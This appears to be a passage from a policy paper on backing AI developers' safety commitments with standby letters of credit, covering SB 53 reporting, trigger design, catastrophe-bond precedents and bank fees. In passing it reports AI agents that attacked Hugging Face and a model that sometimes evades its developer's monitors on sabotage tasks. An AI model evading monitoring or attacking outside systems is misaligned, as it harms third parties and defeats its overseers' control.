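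If Google had posted a bond with a report due on the release date, any of the three designs could have handled the case. T could have signed a true statement the next day that the report was missing. A registry could have certified that it had received nothing. Under the reverse design, the bank would have had no report.

Any dispute would probably have been about the meaning of "release". Google called the March version experimental and gave that as its reason for not yet publishing a card. SB 53 leaves some room for the same argument today. A developer must publish a transparency report before or at the same time as "deploying a new frontier model", according to the text on Counsel Stack, a legal database. Under the act, a developer does not deploy a model by giving it to outsiders mainly so that they can help develop or evaluate it. That exclusion doesn't seem to cover a model that ordinary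 customers pay to use, but a developer could still argue otherwise.

A duty that starts at deployment also misses models a company uses only internally. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 ran on models still in testing, and the incident triggered no disclosure rule under SB 53. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has since asked the state to extend the law to models in training or evaluation. D's bond avoids both problems by using fixed calendar dates. Each report would have to cover the most capable model D had in use on the first day of the month the report was due, even if only D's staff could use it. Neither the bank nor T would then have to decide when a release took place.

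The full $20 million shouldn't fall due at once. If D lost everything by missing the deadline by a day, it would have no financial reason to publish after that. The amount could instead grow by $2 million for each full week of delay, up to $20 million. A report that reached the bank on 21 July, three weeks late, would then cost D $6 million. Article 17 lets T make several demands, so T could collect in stages. T would have to calculate the amounts carefully, and D would have to check them, because article 19 does not require the bank to recalculate a beneficiary's figures under a formula.

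### A system card without risk tiers

A report that appears on time can still lack something the developer promised, and SB 53 provides the best public example. The act uses the same thresholds for computing power and revenue as the Illinois law, but its revenue threshold only separates large developers from the rest, as National Law Review explains. Every covered developer must publish transparency reports. A large developer must also publish a framework and comply with it, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. Its transparency reports must summarise the catastrophic risk assessments it made under that framework and their results.

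In May 2026 OpenAI published a new framework to meet these requirements. It covers four kinds of risk: cyber offense; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It defines capability tiers numbered one to three for all of them except harmful manipulation.

In September the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company had released GPT-5.6 (first as a preview) and GPT-6 Astra with system cards that did not mention the tiers. OpenAI said it was confident it complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which has no loss-of-control category.

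The missing tiers matter more for some risks than for others. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates the model "Critical" for cybersecurity and describes an ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. This closely resembles Tier 3 for cyber offense in the new framework, so an expert could fill in the missing number. The tier for loss of control is harder to infer. Tier 2 includes a model that can *reliably* evade monitoring, and the card reports that Astra can *sometimes* evade OpenAI's internal monitors when asked to carry out certain sabotage tasks. Even with a great deal of relevant evidence in the card, readers have to guess which tier OpenAI would choose.

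It is less clear whether OpenAI promised to publish the tiers. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* says that OpenAI estimates risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and publishes "details of these assessments" in system cards or other reports when a model launches. The Midas Project can fairly argue that a tier is the main result of such an assessment. OpenAI can answer that "details" doesn't mean every result. The two had a similar argument in February over GPT-5.3-Codex, when OpenAI called the wording of its Preparedness Framework "ambiguous", according to Fortune (2026).

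No court or regulator appears to have settled the question. Updates to the Astra card through September 29 listed no added tiers. California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI that day, but *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Department of Justice, 2026) ties the subpoena to the Hugging Face incident and others like it. The state sued on November 15 (California Department of Justice, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The title page of its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites unfair competition and public nuisance laws and does not mention SB 53.

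The complaint also alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If that is true, even a regulator with legal powers would have trouble certifying quickly what a developer had failed to do.

If D published a card like Astra's, the result would depend on which design its bond used:

- T could sign a statement that D had left out the promised tiers, and the bank would pay. D could sue to get the money back, and a court would then have to interpret the framework. A cautious trustee might not sign at all.
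- A registry could not certify that D had filed nothing, because it would have the card, so T would get nothing.
- Under the reverse design, D would present the card itself. If the letter asked only for "a safety report", the bank would have to accept any document that seemed to do the job of one, and the $20 million would drop out of the letter.

The reverse design works best when no report exists and works badly when a report leaves something out. A registry or bank clerk can see that nothing arrived, but can't tell that a long document lacks a promised part unless the bond lists the parts.

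### Listing what the report must contain

The letter could require a report with named headings and a tier number beside each kind of risk. If the line "Loss of control: Tier __" were missing or blank, the clerk would reject the report without having to know what loss of control means. The clerk would also reject a report that said "Critical" instead of giving a number, because the clerk has no way to convert one scale into the other.

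D should check that it can fill in the headings from its framework before copying them into the letter. OpenAI's framework, for example, has no tier for harmful manipulation, because OpenAI calls its approach to that category exploratory. If a letter based on that framework required a tier in all four categories, D would have to invent one or lose $20 million.

The list also has to stay the same when the framework changes. SB 53 lets a developer modify its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so D could drop a category that had become awkward. The letter would still list the same headings, because D can't amend it without T's agreement.

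The bank shouldn't have to search a report of several hundred pages. D could present a signed one-page summary with a line for each required item, along with the registry's receipt for the full report. The receipt should identify the version, because these reports change after publication. In the four weeks after releasing Astra, OpenAI corrected some test scores in the card, removed a chart and added two appendices.

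### Filing an empty report

D could still put almost nothing under a heading. Under "Loss of control", D might write only that it takes the risk seriously and follows its framework. If the letter requires only the heading, the bank has to accept that section.

Developers already write sections like that with no bond at stake. The Astra card's "Model Data and Training" section says little about the data except that OpenAI used diverse datasets and filtered them, partly to reduce personal information. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gave zero points for data acquisition methods to a slightly fuller passage about the earlier models o3 and o4-mini, even though that passage named the public internet, outside partners and users as sources.

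The summary sheet can help by requiring D to commit to specific facts. For each kind of risk, it could require the tier and, for each test, the name, date, tester, result and the page of the report that describes it. Under the letter's terms, a blank line or "not applicable" would make the sheet defective, so D could no longer comply by submitting only a paragraph about its values.

Specific answers also make evasion riskier for D. D can usually write a vague section without saying anything false, but a made-up test result would be false, and SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If D wrote that an outside laboratory had tested Model M on 3 May, one call to the laboratory could disprove it. It would be foolish for a company of D's size to risk a state penalty and a scandal to save $20 million.

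D could mislead the bank without lying by choosing an easy test. It might ask Model M ten simple questions about evading monitors, report truthfully that the model failed them all, and write "Tier 1". Every line on the sheet would be complete and accurate, and the bank would accept it. Somebody has to judge whether the test was any good, because checking the sheet against a list of headings wouldn't reveal the problem. D could promise separately to use tests that meet a named standard, and Auditor A could sign an adverse certificate if it found that D had broken that promise. The auditor would be under the same financial pressure as before, but would have only one narrow question to judge.

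A required list could also make reports less candid. The Astra card discloses that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, which a company's lawyers might have chosen to leave out. If $20 million depended on a one-page sheet, D might put its effort into the sheet and write less in the rest of the report. The bond would therefore be safer with a short list of facts that outsiders most need and can't find elsewhere.

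D would be a poor choice to write that list, since it would pick questions it can answer comfortably. California may eventually do some of this work, since Singer and colleagues list how detailed frameworks must be among the choices the state still has to make. Until then, the charity that watches T could draft the list before the bank issues the letter, and D could refuse to post the bond if it found a question unreasonable.

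## When the document and the facts disagree

D's bank pays based on documents, so D's bond can go wrong in two ways. In a wrongful payment, the bank pays even though D kept all its commitments, for example because Auditor A tested an old version of Model M. In a missed breach, D breaks a commitment and keeps its money, perhaps because the auditor never saw the logs that would have revealed the breach.

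Most of the law on standbys and guarantees concerns wrongful payments, because an applicant that has lost money has a reason to sue. Missed breaches rarely reach a court, but they are probably the bigger problem for a safety bond.

### How large a temptation the bond can outweigh

Suppose D would gain something by breaking commitment 7, say by releasing Model M a month before its access controls are ready. Four numbers determine how strongly the bond discourages this:

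- *B* is the sum the bank pays.
- *a* is the chance that the trigger document appears if D breaks the commitment.
- *f* is the chance that it appears if D keeps the commitment.
- *r* is the share of wrongful payments that D later recovers from T.

If D breaks the commitment, it expects to lose *a* × *B*. If D keeps it, D still has a chance *f* of losing *B*, but on average it gets back the share *r*, so its expected loss is (1 − *r*) × *f* × *B*. The bond makes a breach more expensive than compliance by the difference between the two:

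*B* × [*a* − (1 − *r*)*f*]

D does better by keeping its promise if a breach would gain it less than this.

With invented values of *B* = $100 million, *a* = 0.6, *f* = 0.05 and *r* = 0.8, a breach costs D $60 million on average. Compliance costs it $1 million on average, because D has a 5% chance of a false alarm that leaves it $20 million poorer after recovery. The bond therefore deters any breach worth less than $59 million to D.

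Now suppose D finds ways to keep the document from appearing, perhaps by narrowing the audit, arguing for months about access or pressuring the auditor. If *a* falls to 0.2, the bond deters only breaches worth less than $19 million. The table compares this with changes to the other numbers.

| Invented case | *a* | *f* | *r* | Bond deters gains below | Expected cost to D of complying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
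| Starting values | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.8 | $59 million | $1 million |
| No false alarms | 0.6 | 0 | 0.8 | $60 million | $0 |
| Twice as many false alarms | 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.8 | $58 million | $2 million |
| D recovers nothing | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0 | $55 million | $5 million |
| D suppresses documents | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.8 | $19 million | $1 million |

Eliminating false alarms would add $1 million to the deterrent, while suppression removes $40 million. To offset the suppression, D would have to post a bond of about $311 million. D also has far more to gain from suppression, because cutting *a* from 0.6 to 0.2 after it has broken a commitment saves it $40 million on average. So designers of safety bonds should probably worry more about missing documents than about false ones.

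The formula assumes that D is risk-neutral, meaning that D treats a 5% chance of losing $20 million as equal to a certain loss of $1 million. It also assumes that lawsuits cost nothing and that T keeps every rightful payment. Realistic legal costs wouldn't change the result much. If it cost D $5 million to prove each false alarm, the $59 million would fall to $58.75 million. The assumption about rightful payments matters much more, because most of the deterrent would disappear without the clause that lets T keep the whole sum.

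Using a single value of *a* also overstates how well the bond works. D knows better than anyone which logs Auditor A will never see, so it would tend to break the commitments it is least likely to be caught breaking.

### The pandemic bonds

Nobody has measured *a* or *f* for a bond like D's, but governments and investors have some experience with catastrophe bonds that pay out based on published data. These bonds pay out for harm rather than for a broken promise, but they show how a trigger fixed in advance can fail.

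The World Bank developed its pandemic bonds after the Ebola outbreak of 2014, when aid had arrived too late. Insurance Journal's *Why World Bank's Controversial Pandemic Bonds Didn't Function as Hoped* (2020) puts the amount of debt at $320 million. Similar contracts with insurers brought the total cover to $425 million. Donors paid the premiums, and the money was meant for the world's poorest countries. The World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) lists the conditions for a coronavirus payment, all of which had to hold:

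- At least 12 weeks had passed since the outbreak began.
- There were at least 250 cases, and at least 250 deaths in the countries that the Bank's two lending arms serve.
- More than one country had at least 20 deaths.
- Laboratories had confirmed more than 20% of the cases.
- Cases in the countries those lending arms serve were growing exponentially.

AIR Worldwide, a risk-modelling firm, checked the growth condition against figures from the World Health Organization (WHO). On 9 April 2020, the first date on which the bonds could have paid, it reported that the outbreak had not met the requirements. The growth condition had first been met on 31 March, but AIR needed two weeks of data to establish this, and confirmed it in a report dated 16 April. On 27 April the facility's steering body divided $195.84 million, the most the facility could pay for a coronavirus, among 64 countries. All the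 money had reached them by 30 September.

GlobalCapital's *World Bank pandemic bond should be the prototype, not the end* defends the general idea but blames the delay on complex criteria. It notes that by mid-April the virus was well advanced in many of these countries. The World Bank points out that when the conditions were met, the poorest countries had only 4,653 cases, or 0.62% of the reported world total. This defence is weak because it relies on the same case counts that critics distrust. Euromoney's *Pandemic bond trigger failure shows flaws of relying on reporting* says the bond predictably failed to pay on 9 April because its design depended on poor countries' ability to report cases.

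Those countries wanted the money but couldn't test enough people, whereas D could easily produce the evidence but would rather not. *a* falls in both cases, but D's reluctance makes the fall harder to fix because sending more test kits won't help.

Each condition for payment may seem reasonable, but together they make payment much less likely. If D's letter required six documents, and each had an independent 90% chance of appearing after a breach, T would get all six only 53% of the time.

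The published data did not make the result obvious in advance either. Professional investors read the same figures and disagreed about what the growth test meant. According to Gulf Times' *Deadly virus fails to trigger World Bank's pandemic*, one asset manager calculated that investors were about to lose money, while another thought cases were still growing too slowly.

### Jamaica's two hurricanes

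Jamaica's catastrophe bond has a simpler trigger, the air pressure at the centre of a storm, which is lower in stronger storms. The 2024 bond gave the government up to $150 million of cover. It divided the island and the nearby sea into 19 boxes, each with its own pressure threshold. If a storm's centre crossed a box with its pressure at or below the threshold, Jamaica would get at least 30% of the money, and more if the pressure was lower.

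Jamaica's catastrophe bond paid nothing after Hurricane Beryl passed just south of the island in July 2024, although the whole island was declared a disaster area and damage and losses came to about $200 million. Artemis' *Jamaica battered by hurricane Beryl, but IBRD catastrophe bond appears safe* reported that the storm seemed to have crossed two of the bond's boxes, which had pressure thresholds of 950 and 940 millibars. At its closest, the storm's pressure was about 959 millibars, too high to trigger a payout in either box but low enough for the next one, which had a threshold of 960. Meenan calculates in *Hurricane Beryl* that Jamaica would have received at least $45 million if the storm had passed 15 km further north or its pressure had been 10 millibars lower.

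This looked like a failure to many people. *Insights Financial Protection* (2024), from CVF-V20, a group of countries vulnerable to climate change, argued that such rigid conditions protect investors and leave Jamaica exposed.

Meenan disagrees. He thinks Beryl was not a case of "basis risk", the insurers' term for the risk that a trigger may not match what the policyholder needs or expects. The designers meant the bond to pay for losses so severe that they occur about once in 42 years. Beryl was roughly the fifth most costly storm in 25 years relative to Jamaica's economy, which makes it more like a one-in-five-year event. The government also had $26.9 million from a regional insurance scheme and a $207 million credit line to meet costs that he estimates at $85 million to $200 million. He admits that 25 years is a short record. He also cites the finance ministry's statement that it never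 expected every storm to trigger every instrument. This is weaker evidence, because the ministry had just bought an expensive bond and had a reason to defend it.

His main point seems right, and it applies to D. Severe damage does not prove that a bond should have paid, because that depends on what the bond covered. If Model M helped somebody carry out a cyberattack next year, D might still have kept all 12 of its commitments. In that case the bond should not pay, even though the public would expect D to lose its $100 million.

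Hurricane Melissa struck in October 2025, and this time Jamaica received the full $150 million. AIR Worldwide based its finding on the storm's path and central pressure, as reported by the US National Hurricane Center (World Bank, 2025). *Beryl Missed, Melissa Paid* (You) reports that AIR confirmed the payout nine days after landfall and that Jamaica had the money by December.

After both results, Jamaica bought the same design again. The World Bank's *Third Catastrophe Bond for Jamaica* (2026) describes a $200 million replacement, issued in May 2026, with the same 19-box grid. Its modelled chance of paying something in a given year is 3.86%, up from 2.34% for the earlier bond. Jamaica may have chosen easier thresholds after Beryl, but the World Bank also switched to a different modelling firm, so the two percentages may not be comparable. Jamaica evidently thinks this kind of trigger is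 worth paying for despite its sometimes disappointing results, though having just received $150 million may have influenced that view.

### Why an audit certificate is different

Jamaica and its investors cannot change the air pressure inside a hurricane, and the National Hurricane Center tracks storms whether or not anyone has issued a bond. D, by contrast, owns the logs, employs the witnesses and decides who enters the building. It has the most influence over the trigger just after a breach, when it has the most to lose.

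Modellers can also use long records of past storms to estimate how often a pressure trigger will pay. There is no such record of AI developers breaking commitments and auditors noticing. If D's bond went five years without paying, nobody could tell whether D had behaved well or *a* was close to zero.

CVF-V20 distinguishes "hard" triggers, such as a pressure reading, from "soft" ones that depend on judgement, such as a government's declaration of an emergency. D's certificate has features of both. The bank clerk sees a hard trigger, a signed form with a number on it, but Auditor A had to use judgement to fill in the number. The strict rules for examining documents don't make that judgement more accurate.

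The closest AI equivalent of air pressure in a hurricane bond might be the kind of measurable event that Reti and Weil propose in AI Frontiers, but the developer would usually own the measuring equipment. A hurricane bond would have the same weakness if its investors owned the only barometer in the Caribbean.

Whether D's safety report reached the bank by 30 June is about as objective as a pressure reading. A deadline could also protect the audit trigger. If the bank also had to pay when no certificate of either kind had arrived by a fixed date, D could no longer avoid a payout by obstructing Auditor A until the year ended. D could still try to get a false clean certificate or send an empty report on time.

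Even measurements of natural events need a rule about which version counts. Artemis notes that the Jamaican bond used storm-track data available almost immediately, while some older bonds waited weeks for a reanalysed version that forecasters might then revise. The earlier data may be less accurate, but it lets everyone find out quickly whether the bond pays out.

### How often are demands unfair?

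The 5% false-alarm rate in D's example is invented. Nobody appears to have published a count of how often beneficiaries of bank guarantees demand money they aren't owed, so there is no real rate from that market to use instead.

Some governments insure exporters against this risk. OPIC's *Special Coverages* describes insurance that a US government agency offered to exporters and contractors against "wrongful calling" of their standbys, defined as a call not justified by the terms of the underlying contract or the invitation for bids. In Britain, the government's *Bond Insurance Policy* covers exporters for up to 100% of their losses from unfair calls. But people also insure against rare events, so these policies are weak evidence of how often such calls happen.

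The most promising source of data is a trade finance register that ICC (2024) compiles from the records of 22 banks, covering up to 23% of the world's transactions. It includes performance guarantees and standbys but focuses on credit risk. A bank needs to know whether its customer will reimburse it, and has no particular reason to record whether the beneficiary deserved the money.

Many disputes also end before anybody rules on them. The law firm Bracewell (2023) reports advising on projects where calling a bond, or merely threatening to, made the parties get serious about settling. When the threat alone is enough, no demand is made, so counts of demands miss the dispute. Bracewell also thinks contractors may raise their prices for an employer who often calls bonds. That wouldn't restrain T, which hires no contractors.

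Lawyers have different impressions of how beneficiaries use on-demand bonds. Lurie (2008), in *On-Demand Performance Bonds*, describes a perception, particularly in England, that beneficiaries can abuse these bonds, and argues that this perception has become less justified as courts have grown more willing to intervene. Clifford Chance's *Singapore court examines calls on on-demand performance bonds for construction projects* (2020) says that Singapore's rule against unconscionable demands deters the "capricious calls" that contractors face elsewhere. Neither supports its judgement with figures, and both judgements could be based on a few memorable cases.

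For D, an honest mistake may be a more realistic danger than abuse. HSF Kramer's *Restraining bond calls* (2024) discusses a dispute between a furniture and construction company and the Church of St Teresa in Singapore. The decision indicates that Singapore courts will be slow to stop a call even if it rests on a contract administrator's honest overcalculation of delay damages. Auditor A could make a similar error.

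### Certainty or accuracy

The best argument for accepting some errors is that the alternative is a trial, which might outlast D's use of the model. The ICC's 1978 rules usually required a judgment or award, which Goode considered the main reason they failed. A fixed trigger also lets everybody plan. D can treat its $1 million expected loss from false alarms as a cost of the bond, much like a premium.

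Speed is less valuable to T than it was to Jamaica, because T has no homes to rebuild. Speed matters in D's case mainly because executives may not care about a bill they expect in ten years, after they have left. Fixed triggers also aren't always faster than human judgement. The World Bank's pandemic facility had a separate pot of cash that its steering body could release at its discretion. In 2019 this pot provided $50 million for an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo, while the facility's bonds paid nothing.

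False certificates, on the other hand, are unfair to a developer that has kept its commitments. With a 5% false-alarm rate, D would have a 23% chance of at least one false certificate in five years. If breaches are rare, a large share of payments will be wrongful. Suppose D breaks a commitment in one year out of ten. A rightful payment then happens in 6% of years and a wrongful one in 4.5%, so about 43% of payments are wrongful. If suppression cuts *a* to 0.2, the wrongful share rises to 69%. D could then truthfully say that most findings against it were wrong, because it had hidden the evidence of other, real breaches.

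D and T can reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. If the letter required certificates from two auditors whose errors were independent, false alarms would almost vanish, but *a* would fall from 0.6 to 0.36 and the bond would deter only gains below about $36 million. If a certificate from either auditor were enough, the bond would deter gains below about $82 million, but D's expected cost of complying would roughly double to $2 million. In practice, a second auditor would help less than this because both would depend on records D gave them.

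Holding the money for a while is a gentler way to protect D. Reti and Weil suggest moving funds into escrow first and releasing them later, which would work here too. The bank could pay T's trust at once, and the trust could wait a year before spending anything. D could then recover a wrongful payment more easily, and *a* would stay the same. This conflicts with making the auditor's certificate final, which would reduce *r* to nearly zero. Finality would weaken deterrence only slightly, since the bond would still deter gains up to $55 million, so the choice between the two depends mostly on how much unfairness D will accept.

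A more serious objection is that the bond rewards D for managing documents, and D might do that instead of making its models safer. Suppose that D, through carelessness, has a 30% chance of breaking a commitment this year. With the starting values, it expects to lose $18.7 million. It has $5 million to spend and two ways to spend it:

- Better safety work would halve the chance of a breach and reduce the expected loss to $9.85 million.
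- Lawyers and consultants who keep adverse findings from appearing would cut *a* to 0.2 and reduce the expected loss to $6.7 million.

D saves more by hiring the lawyers, and the public gets a bond but no extra safety. The result depends on how far paperwork can lower *a*. If the contract protected the auditor well enough that the lawyers could lower *a* only to 0.4, D's expected loss would be $12.7 million, and the safety work would be the better investment.

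## What the bank charges and how long its promise lasts

Once the bank has paid T, D has to reimburse the bank. Under article 22 of the ICC's guarantee rules, D can't withhold the money while waiting for its copy of T's demand.

The bank therefore takes the risk that D cannot repay it, and has little reason to care whether D behaves safely. If D breaks commitment 7 while it has $2 billion in its accounts, the bank waits a few days at most to be repaid. If D keeps all 12 commitments but runs out of money, and T then draws because of an auditor's mistake, the bank could lose most of the $100 million.

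This leaves the penalty on D as long as D is solvent and doesn't pass the loss to someone else. If an insurer covered rightful demands, D would lose only its premium, so the contract with T should forbid such insurance. Insurance against unfair demands, which some governments sell to exporters, would do no harm, because it pays only when D has kept its promise.

### The yearly fee

Published fees for standbys vary widely. Standard Chartered's *SCBT Standard Trade Tariff* (2026), which applies in Thailand from August 2026, sets 2.5% of the letter's amount a year. The bank's price list for the Philippines, *Standard Fees and Charges*, sets 1.5%. FHLB Des Moines, a Federal Home Loan Bank that serves American banks and insurers, charges 0.115% for one type of standby but requires the same collateral as for a loan. On $100 million, these rates come to $2.5 million, $1.5 million and $115,000 a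 year.

A company of D's size would negotiate its own rate. National Bank of Canada's *Fee Guide Import Export Trade Finance Solutions* (2023) lists no annual commission for standbys, and the bank provides rates on request. The example below assumes a fee of 1%, or $1 million a year.

Collateral can cost more than the fee. According to *Working with Letters of Credit* (Cavanaugh, Sirven and colleagues, 2023), the reimbursement agreement usually requires the applicant to post liquid collateral, such as a certificate of deposit, or to assign accounts to the bank. A company with excellent credit can probably avoid this, but a young AI company that spends more than it earns might not be able to. Suppose D's money costs it 8% a year and the bank pays 4% on the deposit (both figures are invented). Full cash collateral would then cost D another $4 million a year.

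### What the fee pays for

Banks rarely have to pay under performance guarantees. The best figures are in *Update to ICC/GCD 2022 Performance Guarantees Paper* (ICC United Kingdom/Global Credit Data, 2023), which uses records from banks that contribute to ICC's trade finance register. From 2016 to 2020, these banks issued about 1.84 million performance guarantees and paid out on 3,889 of them, or 0.2%. For financial guarantees, which back debts and rent, the share was 1.7%.

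After paying a claim, the bank loses money only if its customer fails to reimburse it. ICC (2025) puts default rates in trade finance below 0.3%, with a slight rise for performance guarantees and standbys in 2024. The ICC sells the detailed figures instead of publishing them. The Paypers' *ICC releases report affirming trade finance's decade-long low risk profile* gives an average default rate of 0.47% for performance guarantees from 2008 to 2018, weighting each customer equally.

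Even when a customer defaults, most beneficiaries never collect. Across 1,789 defaulted facilities, the ICC United Kingdom/Global Credit Data paper found that banks paid out an average of 10% of the amount they had guaranteed. They eventually lost about half of what they paid. Multiplying these averages gives a very rough expected loss:

0.47% × 10% × 50% = 0.0235% a year

On $100 million, that is $23,500, a small fraction of a $1 million fee.

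The real figure for D's letter would be higher. A builder in default with its bank may still finish the job, in which case its customer has no reason to demand payment. But D's letter should let T draw the whole sum if the bank declines to renew it, and the bank would probably decline if D were failing. If T always drew in full when D defaulted, the expected loss would be ten times as large, or $235,000. AI developers may also default more often than the exporters and builders in these records.

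Capital rules explain more of the fee. Regulators require banks to fund part of their risky business with shareholders' money, and the international Basel rules, which BIS (2025) publishes, first convert each guarantee into an equivalent loan:

| Type of promise | Share that counts as a loan |
|---|---|
| Standby that guarantees a debt | 100% |
| Performance bond, or standby for a particular transaction | 50% |
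| Short-term letter of credit for a shipment of goods | 20% |

It isn't obvious which category a safety bond belongs in. It backs performance, but publishing a safety framework isn't much like a "transaction". If the bank's supervisor accepted 50%, D's $100 million letter would count as a $50 million loan. With a standard risk weight of 100% and a minimum capital ratio of 8%, the bank would need $4 million of capital. If the supervisor counted the full $100 million, the bank would need $8 million. To earn 12% a year on that capital (an invented target), the bank would have to make $480,000 a year from the letter in the first case and $960,000 in the second, before its other costs.

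National rules differ, and some have become more lenient. Global Credit Data reports that its figures helped persuade the UK's bank regulator to lower the conversion factor for performance guarantees. *Federal Reserve and Banking Agencies Announce Sweeping Overhaul of Bank Capital Rules*, by Aschettino and Pippett, reports that US regulators proposed in 2026 to reduce banks' capital requirements generally. Lower requirements could reduce D's fee somewhat, though banks don't have to pass on the saving.

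### Why a catastrophe bond costs more

In AI Frontiers, Reti and Weil estimate that an AI catastrophe bond would pay investors 10–14% a year. They assume that investors would lose 2% of their money in an average year and would want another 8–12%, or four to six times the expected loss, for taking such an uncertain risk. That multiple is higher than the two to five typical of past catastrophe bonds because nobody has good data on AI disasters.

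At those rates, $100 million of cover would cost D $10–14 million a year, at least ten times the standby fee. But the two payments buy different things, as shown in the table, which ignores collateral and assumes that D can reimburse its bank.

| What happens during the year | D's cost with the standby | D's cost with the catastrophe bond |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $1 million | $10–14 million |
| T draws because D broke a commitment, but no catastrophe follows | $101 million | $10–14 million |
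| A catastrophe happens although D kept every commitment | $1 million, plus whatever D owes the victims | $10–14 million, and investors pay up to $100 million of the damage |

The bank charges little for the standby because D keeps the expensive risk. With the starting values in the earlier deterrence formula, D would expect to pay $2 million a year, including the fee and false alarms, if it kept its commitments, and $61 million if it broke one.

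A catastrophe bond costs more, but it also provides some information about risk. Investors who might lose their whole investment have a reason to study D's safety practices, and Reti and Weil point out that if nobody bought the bonds at a plausible price, the risk might be greater than developers or regulators had assumed. The fee for D's letter would reflect D's finances, so the public would learn almost nothing from it about D's models.

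### Whether $100 million is enough

The $100 million is large compared with the fines in state law. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) lists a maximum penalty in California of $1 million per violation, which equals one year's fee for the letter. New York's limits match the $1 million and $3 million in Illinois. If D broke all 12 commitments and an Illinois court treated each as a separate violation, the fines could reach $34 million.

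The $100 million looks much smaller compared with revenue. A developer that barely met the state laws' $500 million revenue threshold would lose a fifth of its yearly revenue. If D took in $20 billion a year (an invented figure), it would lose less than two days' revenue. Alphabet, which owns Google, reported revenue of about $350 billion for 2024, most of it from advertising, so $100 million is about two and a half hours of its revenue.

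Revenue is only a rough guide because deterrence depends on how much D gains by breaking the commitment. Under the same formula, a $100 million bond deters gains below $59 million. If releasing Model M a month early were worth $500 million to D, the bond would have to be about $850 million. D could easily afford the 1% fee of $8.5 million. Finding the banks might be harder, since they would probably want to split the risk among several banks and might ask for collateral. A payment would also embarrass D, and the embarrassment might hurt D more than losing the money, but a payment on a $1 million bond would embarrass D about as much.

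The bond also has to grow with the company. If D's revenue doubled every year, a bond worth 0.5% of revenue today would be worth 0.125% of revenue in two years. Cavanaugh and colleagues warn that an automatic increase in the letter's amount won't work unless the applicant also amends its agreement with the bank and provides more security. D could instead promise T a larger letter each January, and T could draw on the old one if the new one didn't arrive.

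### How D could let the bond lapse

A safety framework usually has no end date, but a bank's promise does. Under article 25 of URDG 758, a guarantee that states neither an expiry date nor an expiry event ends three years after issue. Under section 5-106 of the Uniform Commercial Code, an American letter of credit with no stated duration ends after one year, and even one that is stated to be perpetual ends after five.

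D could use this to escape payment. Suppose its letter expires on 31 December 2028, and D releases Model M in November without the access controls it promised. Auditor A examines D's records in the new year and signs an adverse certificate on 15 March 2029. T now has the document that would trigger payment, but the letter of credit has expired. D would only need to delay the audit until the new year, without hiding anything from A.

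The usual solution is an "evergreen" clause, which renews the letter automatically each year. D's letter should require the same 120 days' notice of non-renewal as the hazardous-waste letters, because the 30 days in the model wording from Cavanaugh and colleagues would leave T very little time.

D can still ask its bank to give that notice under an evergreen clause. T therefore also needs a right to draw the whole sum if D misses a deadline for replacing the letter. Waste regulators have this right, and many standbys provide it. T's trust would hold the drawn money as security until Auditor A had signed a form for every period the bond covers.

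The contract must require D to replace the letter, or T couldn't truthfully say that D was in breach. It should also bar T from keeping the money merely because D missed this deadline. If Auditor A later signs the clean form, D gets its $100 million back. D would still have a strong reason to renew, because otherwise it would have to find $100 million in cash at once.

A company is unlikely to sign a bond it can never end. A five-year term would fit the auditor's appointment and the trustee's prepaid fees. The last letter would have to run for at least nine months after the final day it covered, to leave time for the audit. D could still wait for the five years to end and then do as it liked, but the contract could at least require D to announce a year in advance whether it would post another bond, so that customers and governments had some warning.

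### Extend or pay

Sometimes T will have a valid claim but not want the money yet. Suppose the last letter expires on 30 September, and Auditor A signs an adverse certificate on 20 August. D says A examined the wrong version of Model M, and A needs two months to check. T still believes the certificate, but the letter will expire before A finishes.

On 1 September, T can send the bank an "extend or pay" demand, asking it to extend the letter to 31 December or pay. Under article 23, the bank may delay payment for up to 30 calendar days, until 1 October, while D and T try to agree. If the bank extends the letter, T's demand counts as withdrawn, and T can make a new one once A has finished. If it doesn't, it must pay T without a further demand, even though the letter has expired by then. The bank may refuse to extend even if D asks it to, perhaps because it no longer trusts D's finances.

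ISP98, which D's standby would probably adopt, also recognises these demands but gives the bank only its normal time for examining documents. If D and T want the 30 days, they should write that period into the letter.

Banks extend guarantees far more often than they pay them. In the ICC United Kingdom/Global Credit Data figures, beneficiaries claimed or banks extended 76,610 performance guarantees, and banks extended about 71,000 of these without paying. Some beneficiaries probably threaten a demand just to get more time. T couldn't honestly do that if D had kept its commitments, because T's demand has to describe a breach. In a year without a breach, T would need the evergreen clause to keep the bond in force.

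### If D becomes insolvent

D's insolvency doesn't release the bank, and American courts generally treat money paid under a letter of credit as the bank's, not the bankrupt company's. But the letter may expire during a long bankruptcy, and D might be unable to pay for the auditor or the safety reports. Standbys sometimes let the beneficiary draw the full sum and hold it as security when the applicant goes bankrupt, and D's letter could do this too. The letter must require a document, such as T's signed statement that D has filed for bankruptcy, because the bank would ignore a condition that no document is required to prove.

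A payment that D makes directly is less secure. Suppose D publishes a report three weeks late and pays T the $6 million itself to avoid a drawing. If D files for bankruptcy within 90 days, its other creditors may be able to recover that money as a "preference", an unfair advantage to one creditor. Cavanaugh and colleagues say contracts therefore often keep the letter in force until 98 days after the last payment. T could then draw on the letter for any money it had to return.

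The deterrent largely disappears when D is close to failing. D's owners expect to lose everything anyway, so a $100 million debt to the bank would mostly hurt the bank and D's other creditors. A desperate company may also be the most tempted to release a model early. If the letter allowed T to draw after D's credit rating was downgraded, T would have the money before D went bankrupt, but the drawing might push D into bankruptcy.

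### If the bank fails

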